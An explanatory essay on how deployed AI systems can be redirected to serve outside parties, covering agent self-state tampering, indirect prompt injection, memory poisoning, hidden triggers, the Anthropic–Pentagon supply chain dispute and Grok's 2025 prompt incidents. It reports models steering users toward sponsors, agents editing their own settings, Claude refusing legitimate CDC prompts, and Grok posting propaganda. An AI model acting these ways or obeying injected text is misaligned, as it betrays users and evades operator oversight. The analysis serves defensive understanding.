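# Whether a deployed AI system can be changed to pursue a foreign operator's goals

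## What can change in a deployed AI system, and who can change it

A deployed AI system consists of a trained model and the instructions, stored data, software and permissions people use it with. Its behaviour can change after release if the company that supplies the model replaces it with a new version, an administrator rewrites the instructions, or an attacker tampers with an update. Some systems can also rewrite parts of their own setup. Most of these changes are routine maintenance, but some could make the system work for someone other than its operator, the person or organisation entitled to decide what it is for. That could be another country's government. Whether this can happen, and whether anyone would notice, depends mostly on which part changed and who was able to change it.

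### The parts of the system

A deployed AI system is built around a large language model, a program that produces text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. The model is made up of weights, which are numbers learned in training that ordinary use does not change. Whoever runs the model places standing instructions, called the system prompt, before every conversation. Many systems also keep a memory of earlier sessions. An agent is a model connected to tools that let it read files, run programs or send messages as well as answer.

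Another program connects these parts. *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (Pirch, Horlboge and colleagues, 2026) describes how it works in open-source agents that run on a user's own machine. The program waits for an event, such as a message or a timer, then looks up the conversation so far and any relevant memory. It builds the system prompt from these, the agent's stored identity, and descriptions of its tools and skills (a skill is a written guide to some task, often by a third party). The model receives this prompt and the user's request. If the model outputs a tool call, the program runs the tool, adds the result to the text and sends the longer text back to the model. This repeats until the task is finished or the agent reaches a step limit. For example, an agent asked to put next week's weather in a spreadsheet takes the user's location from memory, fetches the forecast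 with one tool and writes the file with another.

The program running an agent often rebuilds the system prompt for each event from several files, any of which may have changed since the last event.

| Part | What it does | Who can usually change it |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Turn input text into output text | The developer, or whoever hosts the file |
| System prompt | Gives standing instructions | Whoever runs the model; sometimes the agent |
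| Memory | Carries information between sessions | The agent, in normal use |
| Tools and skills | Let the agent act | Their authors, through updates; whoever installs them |
| Settings and permissions | Limit what the agent may do | The operator; sometimes the agent |
| Joining program | Assembles the input, carries out the output | Its developers, through updates |

*Self-State Attacks on Self-Hosted AI Agents* (Chen, Denis and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "self-state" for the stored memory, instructions and settings that an agent reads back and that shape its later behaviour. Under the paper's definition, a file belongs to self-state if changing it can influence the agent's future decisions, tool use or retained knowledge, whatever the file's name. An agent needs write access (the ability to change a given part) to at least some of its self-state to remember anything.

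### Same weights, different behaviour

A compact way to write what the model does is

y ~ p_θ(y | s, m, x)

where θ is the weights, s the instructions, m the memory and x the current input, including whatever the tools have returned. The model assigns a probability to each possible output, and y is a draw from that distribution. Because it is a draw, the same system can answer the same question differently on Monday and Tuesday, and one odd answer is weak evidence that anything has changed. Rates over many trials are better evidence.

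If s is replaced with an edited version s′, p_θ(y | s′, m, x) generally differs from p_θ(y | s, m, x), even though θ is the same in both. The same is true of edits to m or x. The formula does not include tools, permissions or the joining program, which determine what text arrives as s, m and x and what happens to y. For example, a y that requests a payment is only text until a program makes the payment. If an agent can write to its own files, y can also become part of a later s or m.

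Suppose a firm uses an AI assistant to order printer paper, and its instruction file says to choose the cheapest supplier that can deliver within the week. Supplier A charges €40 a box and Supplier B charges €52, and both deliver on time. In a hundred orders of one box each, the assistant picks B twice. Someone then adds a line to the file telling it to prefer Supplier B where possible. In the next hundred orders, the assistant picks B ninety times, and the firm pays €1,056 more than before. Its engineers compare the weights with the developer's original and correctly find no difference, because the change is in s.

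Those figures are invented, but researchers have measured something similar. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 models a system prompt suggesting, but not requiring, that they favour certain sponsoring airlines. Each model then had to recommend one of two flights, with the sponsored flight costing nearly twice as much. Eighteen of the 23 recommended the sponsored flight more than half the time; Grok 4.1 Fast did so in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. These rates alone do not show how much the sponsorship line affected the recommendations, but the researchers also tested the effect of adding an instruction to serve only the customer, only the company, or both equally. Most models shifted in the expected direction. GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 Mini, however, mostly recommended the sponsored flight more often whichever instruction they received, often in over 90% of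 trials even when told to serve only the customer. Someone who edits a system prompt can therefore be fairly confident that the model's behaviour will change, but less confident that it will change as intended.

*Just Ask for a Table*, a reproduction by Maier, Sopa and colleagues (2026), varied the input x instead. Ten open-weight models (models whose weights anyone can download and run) recommended the sponsored flight in 46.9% of trials on average. When the user first asked for a neutral comparison table, the figure fell to 1.0%. Part of that fall may have occurred only because a table leaves less room for a recommendation. Still, one short request nearly eliminated the sponsored recommendations without any change to the models.

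In the same experiment, GPT-4o, which OpenAI runs on its own servers, recommended the sponsored flight in 45% of trials, whereas the original results implied about 71%. Maier and colleagues say the simplest explanation is that the name "gpt-4o" covers several versions of the weights and that OpenAI adjusted the model between the two experiments. If so, a customer's system would have changed without the customer changing anything.

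Companies are already trying the paper-supplier trick on other people's assistants. Microsoft (2026) reported that a growing number of firms hide instructions in "Summarize with AI" buttons on web pages. A click sends the assistant a request to remember the firm as a trusted source or to recommend it first. The request targets the assistant's memory, m.

### Foreign operators, and systems that change "by themselves"

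A foreign operator is any party outside the operator's authority who directs the system. It may be an unauthorised outsider of any nationality, such as a thief, a competitor or a stranger with a web page, whose main problem is gaining access. It may also be a foreign state, or a company subject to that state's law. Such a company may already have legitimate access because it built and maintains the product.

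Which defences work depends on who is making the change. Signing, for instance, attaches cryptographic proof of who issued a file and that nobody has altered it since. It protects well against a stranger who forges an update, but it gives no protection against a manufacturer whose government orders it to issue a harmful one, because the signature is genuine.

"By itself" is also ambiguous, since someone who asks whether an AI system could change by itself may mean a change with no outside cause. Weights in ordinary use do not change this way, and a US court has found that deployed Claude models are static. An agent's self-state does change this way. In 60 ordinary test runs with no attacker present, Chen and colleagues recorded 32 in which the agent altered its own memory, instructions or settings while working. An agent could conceivably drift into bad behaviour through such edits, but it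 seems much less likely to drift into serving one particular outsider without any input from that outsider.

An outsider may also prompt an agent to make the change by writing text that the agent reads. The agent then makes the edit under its own permissions and appears in the logs as the author.

Or the supplier changes the system through an update channel, the route by which new software, instructions or weights reach a system already in use, while the operator does nothing. What looks spontaneous to the operator is a scheduled release to the supplier. (A hidden trigger, an input that sets off behaviour trained into the weights in advance, can produce the same impression when no part has changed at all.)

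### Why a model can take a stranger's text for an instruction

Outsiders usually prompt an agent through indirect prompt injection, in which they hide instructions in material the agent reads and the agent follows them as if they came from its user. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, published in December 2025, David C, a technical director at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, gives the example of a recruiter's system that scores CVs. A candidate with no account on the system, and without breaking into it, hides a sentence in the CV telling the system to approve it for interview. The piece warns security engineers against treating this weakness like SQL injection, in which text typed into a web form could run as a database command. Engineers fixed SQL injection by handling commands and data separately, so that the database cannot execute the data. A language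 model has no such division to enforce, because it receives everything as one sequence of tokens and predicts the next. Developers can label the untrusted parts or train the model to give the operator's instructions priority, which makes attacks harder but does not create a boundary between instructions and data.

Pant, Lohani and Kumar (2026), in *On the Inseparability of Instructions and Data in Shared-Embedding Sequence Models*, turn this into a theorem. A model first converts each token into a list of numbers, using one table for everything, so the word "approve" gets the same numbers whether the operator or a stranger wrote it. Now suppose a classifier has to tell from the model's internal numbers whether a piece of text came from a trusted source. If trusted and untrusted pieces are equally common, the lowest error rate that any classifier can reach is

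P_e* = ½(1 − TV)

where TV, the total variation distance, runs from 0 when the two kinds of text produce identical distributions of numbers to 1 when the distributions do not overlap. At a TV of 0.9 the best possible classifier is still wrong 5% of the time. For the initial table the overlap is certain. Deeper in the model, where position and context have entered the calculation, Pant and colleagues assume it, citing the success of published attacks, and a sceptic could reasonably push on that assumption. They then add that one message has endlessly many possible encodings, and that finite training cannot certify that a model will treat them all alike when it decides whether to use a tool or write to memory.

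The theorem limits what can be guaranteed and does not estimate how often attacks succeed. The property it describes is also weaker than safety. A model that obeyed every instruction hidden in a web page, however the attacker encoded it, would be perfectly consistent and would satisfy the property. The theorem does not rule out designs that separate trusted from untrusted text by construction, or that let a program outside the model make decisions about tools and memory. An operator can add such a program without retraining the model.

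Even a clean separation of instructions from data would not fully protect an agent. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) treats this separation as an open research problem and points out that hostile data can corrupt what an agent passes to its tools even if the agent follows no hidden instruction. For example, Supplier B could publish a false price, which the agent could then pass to its tools.

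### The confused deputy

In computer security, the underlying problem was called the "confused deputy" long before language models. Hardy's *The Confused Deputy* tells a "nearly true story" from Tymshare, a company that rented out computer time. Its compiler, a program that translates code, had permission to write in its own directory so that it could record usage statistics. The company's billing file was in the same directory. Users could name a file to receive the compiler's debugging output, and one user named the billing file. The user didn't have permission to write to that file, but the compiler did, so it overwrote the file and the billing information was lost.

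The compiler held permissions from two sources, the company and the user, and had no way to indicate which it was using. Nobody stole a password, and the compiler had no bug in the usual sense. A confused deputy is a program, like this compiler, that someone tricks into misusing its legitimate permissions. Hardy favoured replacing bare file names with "capabilities", references that identify a file and carry the permission to use it. The compiler would hold one for the statistics file and the user would supply another for the debugging output, which would prevent the mix-up.

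An agent that reads web pages and can also edit its own instruction file is in the same position as the compiler, except that almost any text might confuse it. David C calls language models "inherently confusable", doubts that anyone will find a complete fix, and advises limiting the damage instead. One rule of thumb in the piece is that while a model processes text from some party, its privileges should drop to that party's. A purchasing assistant reading Supplier B's website would then have no more power over its own instructions than Supplier B has. In May 2026, CISA (2026), the US cybersecurity agency, announced guidance on AI agents, produced jointly with the US National Security Agency and agencies from four other countries. The announcement names privilege escalation among the risks. According to TechInformed, the guidance includes a confused deputy scenario and warns that a single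 compromise can do more damage when an agent has too many privileges.

### Four questions for each case

The seemingly dissimilar cases of court rulings, hacked agents and remotely updated vehicles can be compared by asking what changed in each, who had write access to it, whether the change persisted, and what would have prevented or revealed it.

In the purchasing assistant's case, one line of the instruction file changed. The weights stayed the same, so checking them could not reveal the change. An administrator, the vendor of the joining program, and the assistant itself might all have write access to the file. If the assistant does, then anyone whose text it reads effectively has write access too.

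A change persists if it outlasts the session in which someone made it. A hidden instruction on a supplier's page might spoil one order, but if it is copied into the assistant's file, it affects every order until someone removes it, even long after the page is gone. This copying can happen by accident. Pirch and colleagues note that when agents condense a long conversation into memory, they may store injected text along with the rest.

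Tampering is hard to prevent or detect when the agent has good reasons to edit the same files. Chen and colleagues tried three operating-system controls that blocked all six of their methods for altering an agent's memory file, but all three also blocked an update that the operator had approved. A standard tool for spotting altered files flagged 52 of 55 attacks, but also all 32 harmless runs in which the agent had updated its own state. Backups restored the damaged files in every test where the agent could not reach the backups, though somebody still had to know which copy predated the attack. The paper-buying firm can protect its purchasing rules more easily because its assistant has no need to edit them. The firm can remove the assistant's permission to change the file, keep a signed copy where the assistant cannot write, and compare the two before each order.

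## Could Anthropic alter Claude inside the Pentagon's networks?

In March 2026 the US Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, formally labelled Anthropic a supply chain risk. Anthropic is an American company that develops Claude, a family of language models that US defence and intelligence agencies had used since 2024. One of the department's stated reasons was that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour while the military was relying on it. Although Anthropic is American, it would be a foreign operator if it redirected the department's systems, because only the department may decide what those systems are for.

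Anthropic sued in two federal courts. A trial judge in California found that the company could not access its models once the Pentagon had them. An appeals court in Washington, D.C. still ruled against Anthropic, largely because the company would also train the next model.

### From a contract dispute to a security claim

Judge Rita Lin's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 27 August 2026) describes how the dispute began. Since March 2025 the department had been using Claude Gov, a set of models for national security users. Anthropic's terms for the department allowed some uses that its ordinary terms did not, such as offensive cyber operations, but prohibited mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare. In autumn 2025 the department asked for a contract permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed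 to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two.

On 24 February 2026 Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree to supply Claude without the restrictions. Otherwise he would designate the company a supply chain risk, or perhaps use the Defense Production Act to force it to do so. Anthropic refused, and on 27 February Hegseth announced the designation.

The two restrictions existed only in the contract. Anthropic had no technical way to enforce them on the department's systems, and it could not see what the department used Claude for.

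Emil Michael, the under secretary for research and engineering, made the technical case against Anthropic, with which he had also been negotiating. In a memorandum dated 2 March, he wrote that the company could "attempt to disable" Claude or alter its behaviour in the middle of a military operation. He warned of "drift", in which the model would get worse as Anthropic introduced new data, and said the department would be running a "black box" that might contain hidden biases or backdoors. "Backdoor" can mean a remote way into a system or a hidden trigger in the model's weights, which call for quite different defences. Judge Lin found nothing in the department's record to explain how any backdoor would work.

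Michael also cited a conversation in which an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation abroad. This made him doubt whether the company would let its software keep working. According to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), press reports in the court record identify the contractor as Palantir and the operation as the January capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro. Judge Lin found no sign that Anthropic had done anything to stop the use. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had told the department before the designation that the company had no objection to it.

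### What Anthropic could reach

Most of the evidence about the technology came from a declaration by Thiyagu Ramasamy, Anthropic's head of public sector. Anthropic's role in deployment ends when it gives the model to the department or one of the department's main contractors. It cannot access, alter or shut down the deployed model, or read the prompts. A monitoring program in Claude Gov assigns risk scores to prompts, but Anthropic cannot see the scores and the program cannot block anything.

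The deployed models also do not degrade or change on their own. To deliver a new version, Anthropic has to train a new model that replaces the old one. Outside cloud providers and the department test the new model before the department approves it for operational use.

Judge Lin treated these facts as undisputed, meaning the government offered no evidence against them. That doesn't establish that an independent engineer inspected the systems, and the witness works for Anthropic. Still, the models run on the department's systems, so the department was well placed to find any remote connection to Anthropic, and its lawyers had strong reason to tell the judge about one.

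Instead, the government backed away from its claim. On 17 March Michael said in a declaration that it was "reasonably likely" that Anthropic's leaders would alter Claude or shut it off before or during an operation. In his next declaration, a week later, he discussed only the risk from new versions. The government's lawyers eventually wrote that real-time access to the deployed model was not the department's "true concern".

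### How well the facts answer the memorandum

The evidence nearly settles that Anthropic could not disable or alter Claude during an operation, because it would need a connection to the model and has none. By contrast, a vendor can cut off access to a model that runs on its own computers. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports, for example, that in June 2026 the government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to two newer models.

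The department can still switch Claude off inside its networks, and presumably so can the contractors and cloud providers that run the platforms. Anthropic could press a contractor to stop using Claude, or accuse the contractor of breaching the terms. This gives Anthropic real leverage, but it depends on other people's decisions and doesn't change the model.

The same goes for the "approval role" in military decisions that Michael said Anthropic had demanded. He later explained that the company had offered to consider exceptions to its two restrictions if the department called to ask in real time. A commander might reasonably find that intolerable, but the delay would come from a contract that the department could refuse to sign.

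Static weights prevent the kind of drift Michael described, because data that Anthropic collects after delivering a model does not enter that model. Engineers also use "drift" for a different problem, in which the model stays the same while the world changes. A model trained in 2025 would have no information about a missile that first appeared in 2026, so its advice on air defence could get worse even though its weights had not changed. The usual remedy is a newer model, which the department would have to get from a supplier.

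"Static" also describes only the weights. If a contractor rewrote the system prompt, Claude could behave differently and Anthropic's declaration would still be true. Anthropic's lack of access shows only that Anthropic couldn't make such a change. To know that nobody could redirect the system, the department would need a similar account of everyone with write access to its other parts.

Static weights offer no reassurance about hidden biases or triggers, because anything Anthropic trained into Claude before delivery would stay there. Isolation would not remove it either. Only testing addresses this concern, and Judge Lin observed that the department's record never discussed its ability to test each model or why such tests would fall short. That is a fair criticism of the record, but it does not establish that the tests would succeed.

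### Replacing a model and patching a program

Anthropic had no live access to Claude inside the Pentagon's networks, so the government's case came to depend on future updates. The government's lawyers said Anthropic might supply a "poisoned" new version.

Whether that is a serious danger depends partly on how a new model differs from a software patch. A patch usually changes a small part of a program, and an engineer with the source code can read the changed lines. Many programs install patches automatically. A new Claude model comes as a complete set of weights. Even if a developer makes it by training an old model further, a very large share of the weights may differ. An engineer could learn almost nothing about the new model's behavior from a list of the differences, so the department has to run the model to see how it behaves.

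A replacement model is harder to inspect than a patch, but it is easier to refuse. It arrives at a known time as a separate object, and the old model keeps working while the department decides whether to accept it. A supplier with an automatic update channel can change a product without any action by the customer, but Anthropic has to get the department to test, approve and install the new model.

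Judge Lin wrote that many defence suppliers could try to slip unwanted functions into an update. But the government had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model, and the only difference she could find was that Anthropic had asked questions and argued in public. Harris and Cho report in *US Federal Government And Anthropic* that by 1 May 2026 the Pentagon had agreed to use AI models and services from xAI, Google and six other companies in its classified systems. Any of those companies that trains its own models has the same opportunity as Anthropic, because it will decide what goes into the next one.

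The department's conduct also made its fear seem insincere. On 4 March, two days after finishing his memorandum, Michael emailed Amodei about the draft contract, saying "I think we are very close here." Judge Lin set the designation aside, concluding that it was a misuse of the statute and unlawful retaliation for Anthropic's speech.

### The D.C. Circuit and the next version

The government had also designated Anthropic under a second law, and challenges to that designation go directly to the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington. In April the court told the parties to address whether Anthropic could affect its models "before or after the models, or updates to them, are delivered". The law firm Jones Walker, which quoted the question, thought the technical case for this designation would fail too if the judges read the record as Judge Lin had.

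By the time the judges ruled, the government had abandoned its claim that Anthropic could manipulate Claude Gov after deployment, according to Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), a law firm analysis. The court still upheld the designation because the judges had asked about Anthropic's role before deployment as well as after. The majority found it sufficient that Anthropic trained the model and could in theory supply updates.

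The D.C. Circuit decided *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026) on 25 September by two votes to one. Judge Gregory Katsas, writing for the majority and joined by Judge Neomi Rao, held that the department had "ample support" for seeing a risk in the continued use of Claude. Anthropic admits that it trains restrictions into its models, and Katsas noted that these had more than once stopped Claude from performing tasks for government users. The argument over the operation abroad had then left the department unsure whether Claude would perform when needed.

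Anthropic had told the court that it had no backdoor or remote "kill switch". The majority replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour when it trains each new version, and that the department cannot use AI systems that "remain trapped in amber" (quoted in Bot Mutiny).

This is the government's best argument, and it is a good one. A military that adopts Claude is adopting a series of models, all designed by the supplier. The department can decline a version it dislikes, but each time it falls further behind what other militaries may be using. Eventually it must either accept what Anthropic offers or take the trouble to change suppliers, possibly at a bad moment. The government's own behaviour supports this. In April 2026, according to news reports that Judge Lin cited, the National Security Agency and NASA began deploying Mythos, a newer Anthropic model. Judge Lin took the government's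 interest in Mythos as a sign that its fear of Anthropic was not genuine. That interest also suggests that agencies are reluctant to stay with an old model.

The evidence that Anthropic would abuse this position is much weaker. The refusals that Judge Lin examined happened in 2025, when the ordinary commercial version of Claude turned down some prompts from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, the US public health agency. Anthropic then worked with its partners and the government to fix the problem, and nothing in the record suggests that the agency suspected malice. The episode shows that restrictions meant for the general public can interfere with legitimate government work, but it is not evidence that Anthropic added a restriction to a model it had already delivered or concealed one in a new model.

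Some of the judges' unease was about language models in general. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the hearing in May, Katsas worried that the model was "still unpredictable" and Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Both remarks are true of Claude and of every model that might replace it. Unpredictability is a reason to test carefully and to keep people in charge of important decisions, but it is weak evidence that a particular supplier is steering the model.

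ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) quotes Katsas as writing that the department "reasonably feared" that Anthropic might manipulate Claude's design to block functions the department considered necessary. The majority did not find that Anthropic probably would sabotage anything. The court was reviewing whether the department's judgement had enough support, which is an easier test to pass.

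### Whether the supplier has to mean harm

The two courts hardly disagreed about the engineering. They reached different results on the security question mainly because Congress had defined "supply chain risk" differently in two laws, 10 U.S.C. § 3252 and 41 U.S.C. § 4713. (The numbers give the title and section of the US Code.)

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Who might cause the harm | "an adversary" | "any person" |
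| What they might do | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, or otherwise subvert" | "sabotage, maliciously introduce unwanted function, extract data, or otherwise manipulate" |
| What they might do it to | National security systems | Covered information technology |
| Whether a bad motive is necessary | Yes, as Judge Lin read it; the D.C. Circuit did not object | No, by two votes to one |
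| Result for Anthropic | Judge Lin set the designation aside | The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation |

Congress passed what became § 3252 in the 2011 defence authorisation act, when it was worried about hostile parties inserting malicious code or counterfeit parts into military systems. Judge Lin read it as covering covert acts and hacks, which are different from a company openly stating its terms and refusing to change them.

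The dispute over Section 4713, which dates from 2018, is about the words "or otherwise manipulate". The majority noted that the definition uses "manipulate" twice and that the word does not always imply bad intent, since people routinely manipulate controls and data. On that reading, training Claude to decline certain tasks manipulates its design so as to "deny" a function to the user. The majority said it had no reason to doubt Anthropic's "noble intentions" but thought them irrelevant because the definition concerns what a company does, not why.

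Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson, dissenting, argued that "manipulate" in § 4713 should mean something deliberately subversive or deceptive, because it follows "sabotage" and "maliciously introduce". She relied on a familiar rule that a general phrase at the end of a list takes its meaning from the specific words before it. For example, a theatre's ban on "stealing, forging or otherwise handling" tickets would not stop its own box office from selling them. Bot Mutiny reports that she did not think the law covered a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement" of restrictions the government disliked. She also pointed out that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's terms or risk the same label.

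Her reading seems more natural, mainly because the majority's covers so much. National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds the Anthropic Ban* points out that any developer who can send software updates could "manipulate" its product in this sense, and that a company able to cut off customers who don't pay could "deny" its use. Almost every software supplier can do at least one of these. Such a broad definition doesn't help an official tell dangerous suppliers from ordinary ones, so the decision depends on whom the official distrusts.

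A rule that ignores motive still has some merit. An operator choosing a supplier cannot be sure of its intentions, and a company with good intentions today may have new owners in three years. A cautious operator should therefore want to know about any power a supplier has to change a system in harmful ways, whatever the supplier's character.

Section 3252 requires malice, but it can still cover an innocent supplier under pressure. It concerns the risk that an adversary may sabotage a system, and its definition does not require the adversary to be the supplier. If a foreign state ordered a reluctant manufacturer to ship a harmful update, the state would presumably count as the adversary. On the majority's reading, § 4713 adds the power to exclude a supplier when no adversary is involved.

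Both laws also require the department to find that "less intrusive measures" are not reasonably available. The obvious ones were to stop buying from Anthropic under ordinary procurement rules, or to test each new model and reject any that failed. Judge Lin found that the department had merely asserted that such measures were inadequate, with no sign that it had considered them. The D.C. Circuit accepted that Hegseth could make a "clean break" and avoid a slow, expensive review of every contractor's use of Claude. A clean break does address a worry about future models, because Anthropic cannot influence the department through models it never installs, but it gives no protection against the next supplier.

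On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argued that the majority had turned a law "aimed at hostile foreign actors" into one that presumptively reaches every government contractor, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*. The government opposed the request on 18 November, saying the case raises no legal questions of broad significance, according to Foretek (2026), in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. Such petitions usually fail, but Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear this case, since it has reversed rulings that favoured the executive in three major cases since 2018. The petition was still pending when Morse wrote on 20 November.

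The department had begun phasing out Anthropic's systems without waiting for the judges to rule. At a hearing in July, a government lawyer said it would finish by 30 September, according to FedScoop's *Record 'has gotten worse for the government' in Anthropic dispute, judge says*.

### What isolation can exclude

If the department had kept Claude, an isolated network would have continued to prevent Anthropic from shutting the model down remotely, reading its prompts or quietly replacing it with a new version. This is a strong control because it does not rely on the company's honesty, and it would block Anthropic's access even if the company became as hostile as Michael feared.

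Isolation does much less to stop insiders. An administrator or contractor with write access can edit the system prompt or install different weights from inside the network. To guard against this, the department would need ordinary internal controls, such as requiring two people to approve a change and comparing the installed weights with the copy it tested.

Text from outsiders also enters the network, because analysts feed the model foreign news reports, intercepted messages and captured documents. Any of these could contain an indirect prompt injection. An isolated network makes it harder for injected instructions to get secrets out, since there may be no outside connection. The instructions could still make the model leave a warning out of a summary, and an officer might act on that incomplete summary.

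### What acceptance testing can exclude

Acceptance testing means checking a new version before using it. In the arrangement Judge Lin described, the testers give the model prompts that resemble real work and compare its answers with those of other models and of people. Anthropic does not run or supervise the tests. That separation is valuable because a supplier that knew the exact prompts could train a model to do well on them and badly elsewhere.

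Tests like these are good at catching the problem the two sides were actually fighting about, which was a model that openly refuses to do certain work. Say the department gives the old and new versions the same 2,000 intelligence tasks. The old version refuses 10 and the new one refuses 90. Chance is a very unlikely explanation for a gap that size, and the testers can read the 90 refusals to see what they have in common. The department can then keep the old version and ask Anthropic for an explanation. (The numbers are made up, but a new restriction broad enough to hamper military work would be hard to miss.)

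Rare failures are more difficult. If a model fails on a fraction p of the prompts it will meet in use, the probability that it passes n randomly chosen tests without a single failure is

(1 − p)^n

Setting this equal to 0.05 gives p ≈ 3/n. After 3,000 tests without a failure, the department could say with 95% confidence that the failure rate is below about one in 1,000. This holds only if the tests resemble the real work. A model that did well on peacetime logistics could do worse in a war, when the requests would be different.

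This method is very unlikely to detect a hidden trigger. If a particular phrase makes the model give false answers, and that phrase appears in one of every ten million prompts, the chance that 3,000 random tests include it is about 0.03%. A clean result would therefore give the department almost no evidence about whether the trigger exists. Whoever planted the trigger could still activate it by putting the phrase in a document that the model was likely to read. Finding such triggers is difficult even for specialists with full access to the weights.

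No one produced evidence that Anthropic had planted a trigger, and the same uncertainty applies to every other supplier's models. The sensible response is to limit what any single model can do if it proves unreliable. For instance, the department could have a second company's model check important conclusions and bar both models from authorising a strike.

Testing also cannot give the department a better model than its suppliers are willing to make. If every new version of Claude declined some task that the department considered lawful and necessary, tests would reveal the refusals, but the department would still lack a model for the task. It could then switch suppliers or try to change Claude on its own. Business Law Today's *When Deft Hands Are Needed* (2026) explains that the department needs contractors to grant it intellectual property rights before it can modify and upgrade military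 AI systems without their help, and that in August 2025 it published a strategy for obtaining those rights. To change a model like Claude, the department would also need access to the weights in a form it could train, and engineers able to remove one restriction without damaging the rest of the model.

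## Grok's system prompt and other changes made on the vendor's servers

Claude's developer had no access to the Pentagon's copy. Most customers instead send text over the internet to a hosted model, which runs on the vendor's computers, and get text back. The vendor can replace the weights, edit the system prompt or change the joining program at any time. The customer usually can't see or refuse the change.

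At least three times in 2025, a change made on the vendor's servers caused Grok, a widely used chatbot from Elon Musk's company xAI, to behave in ways that xAI then disowned. Users of the social network X, which xAI owned by then, can tag Grok in a post, and it replies in public.

### An unauthorised edit in May 2025

At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May, someone changed the system prompt of the Grok bot on X. The bot began to bring up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa, which largely lack evidence, in replies to unrelated posts. Even a question about why enterprise software is hard to replace could prompt such a reply, according to VentureBeat. The replies were public and bizarre, so users quickly noticed them and shared screenshots.

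xAI explained that the edit had told Grok to give a specific response on a political topic, and that whoever made it had circumvented the company's review process for prompt changes. It didn't name the person, publish the inserted text or say when or how it undid the edit. Since xAI's statement described the incident as something that had happened "yesterday", the edit was probably live for a day or less.

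One of Grok's replies to a user said that "some rogue employee" was to blame, but this is not evidence, because a language model has no record of who edited its prompt. However, xAI promised to stop its employees from changing the prompt without review, which implies that one of them had. This person was able to edit the prompt but had no authority to change it this way. Grok was therefore pursuing a foreign operator's goals that day, even though the operator worked for xAI.

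An employee had made a similar edit in February, adding an instruction to ignore sources that mention Musk or Donald Trump spreading misinformation. The xAI cofounder Igor Babuschkin said the employee had done so "without asking anyone at the company for confirmation", as Fortune (2025) reported. X users found the instruction itself because xAI deliberately left Grok's prompts unprotected. Two such edits in three months suggest that an employee could skip xAI's review procedure because no technical barrier enforced it.

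After the May incident, xAI promised to publish Grok's system prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, add checks so that no employee could change a prompt without review, and staff a monitoring team around the clock.

### Old instructions return in July

Less than two months later, Grok was praising Hitler and calling itself "MechaHitler". xAI traced this to an update, made at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July, to code that prepares the bot's input. The updated code added a block of old, discarded instructions to the prompt. In its statement of 12 July, reproduced on the Dutch web page *Groks instructies*, xAI said the model's weights were not involved.

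xAI's engineers looked for the lines responsible through ablations, meaning that they removed parts of the instructions and checked whether the behaviour stopped. They blamed three lines. One told Grok that it was "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct". Another told it to match the tone and context of the post it was answering, and the third to reply like a human and keep things engaging. The second and third look harmless. But in a thread full of hate speech, a bot that matches the tone and tries to be engaging will produce more hate speech. The instructions came from xAI, and strangers on X supplied the extremism.

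The faulty prompt was live for 16 hours. xAI noticed the problem on the morning of 8 July but left the bot running until 3:13 p.m. In its first public response, xAI thanked "the millions of users on X" for helping it find problems quickly, as quoted in Bloomberg Government's *Musk's xAI Working to Remove Grok's 'Inappropriate' Posts* (2025). The engineers reversed the change by deleting the appended block, then tested the bot on simulated copies of the threads that had triggered the inappropriate posts. xAI also "refactored the entire system", according to Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* (2025).

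xAI's promises in May to monitor Grok and publish its prompts had not helped much. If the monitoring team was already at work, it still took most of a day to stop the bot. The promise to publish prompts failed more clearly. The programmer Simon Willison pointed out in *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt* that the line about political correctness appeared nowhere in the history of xAI's published prompts, so anyone who checked GitHub on 8 July would have read a different prompt from the one the model was receiving.

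The accident may not fully explain what happened. According to PBS, xAI had deliberately added an instruction to Grok's public prompt over the preceding holiday weekend, telling it not to shy away from "politically incorrect" claims. That instruction is close in meaning to one of the old lines xAI blamed. xAI's ablations might show how much each instruction contributed, but the company released only its conclusions.

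The New York Times found that the deliberate edits changed how Grok answered political questions. According to The Decoder, the Times's reporters put 41 such questions to Grok under the different system prompts xAI had used over time. Asked whether the left or the right had been more violent since 2016, Grok declined to answer under the prompt of 16 May, citing a lack of "neutral statistics", but gave an answer under the prompt of 6 July. The test shows that authorised edits can shift the opinions a model expresses in ways that few users would recognise from a single conversation. It doesn't establish that the July prompt would have produced praise for Hitler without the accident.

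### Why one edit reaches everyone

The vendor stores the system prompt on its own servers. Once an employee saves a new version, the next request from any user can include it. Customers don't have to download or install anything, so they have no chance to refuse the change. As with the paper-buying assistant, checking the weights would not reveal the change.

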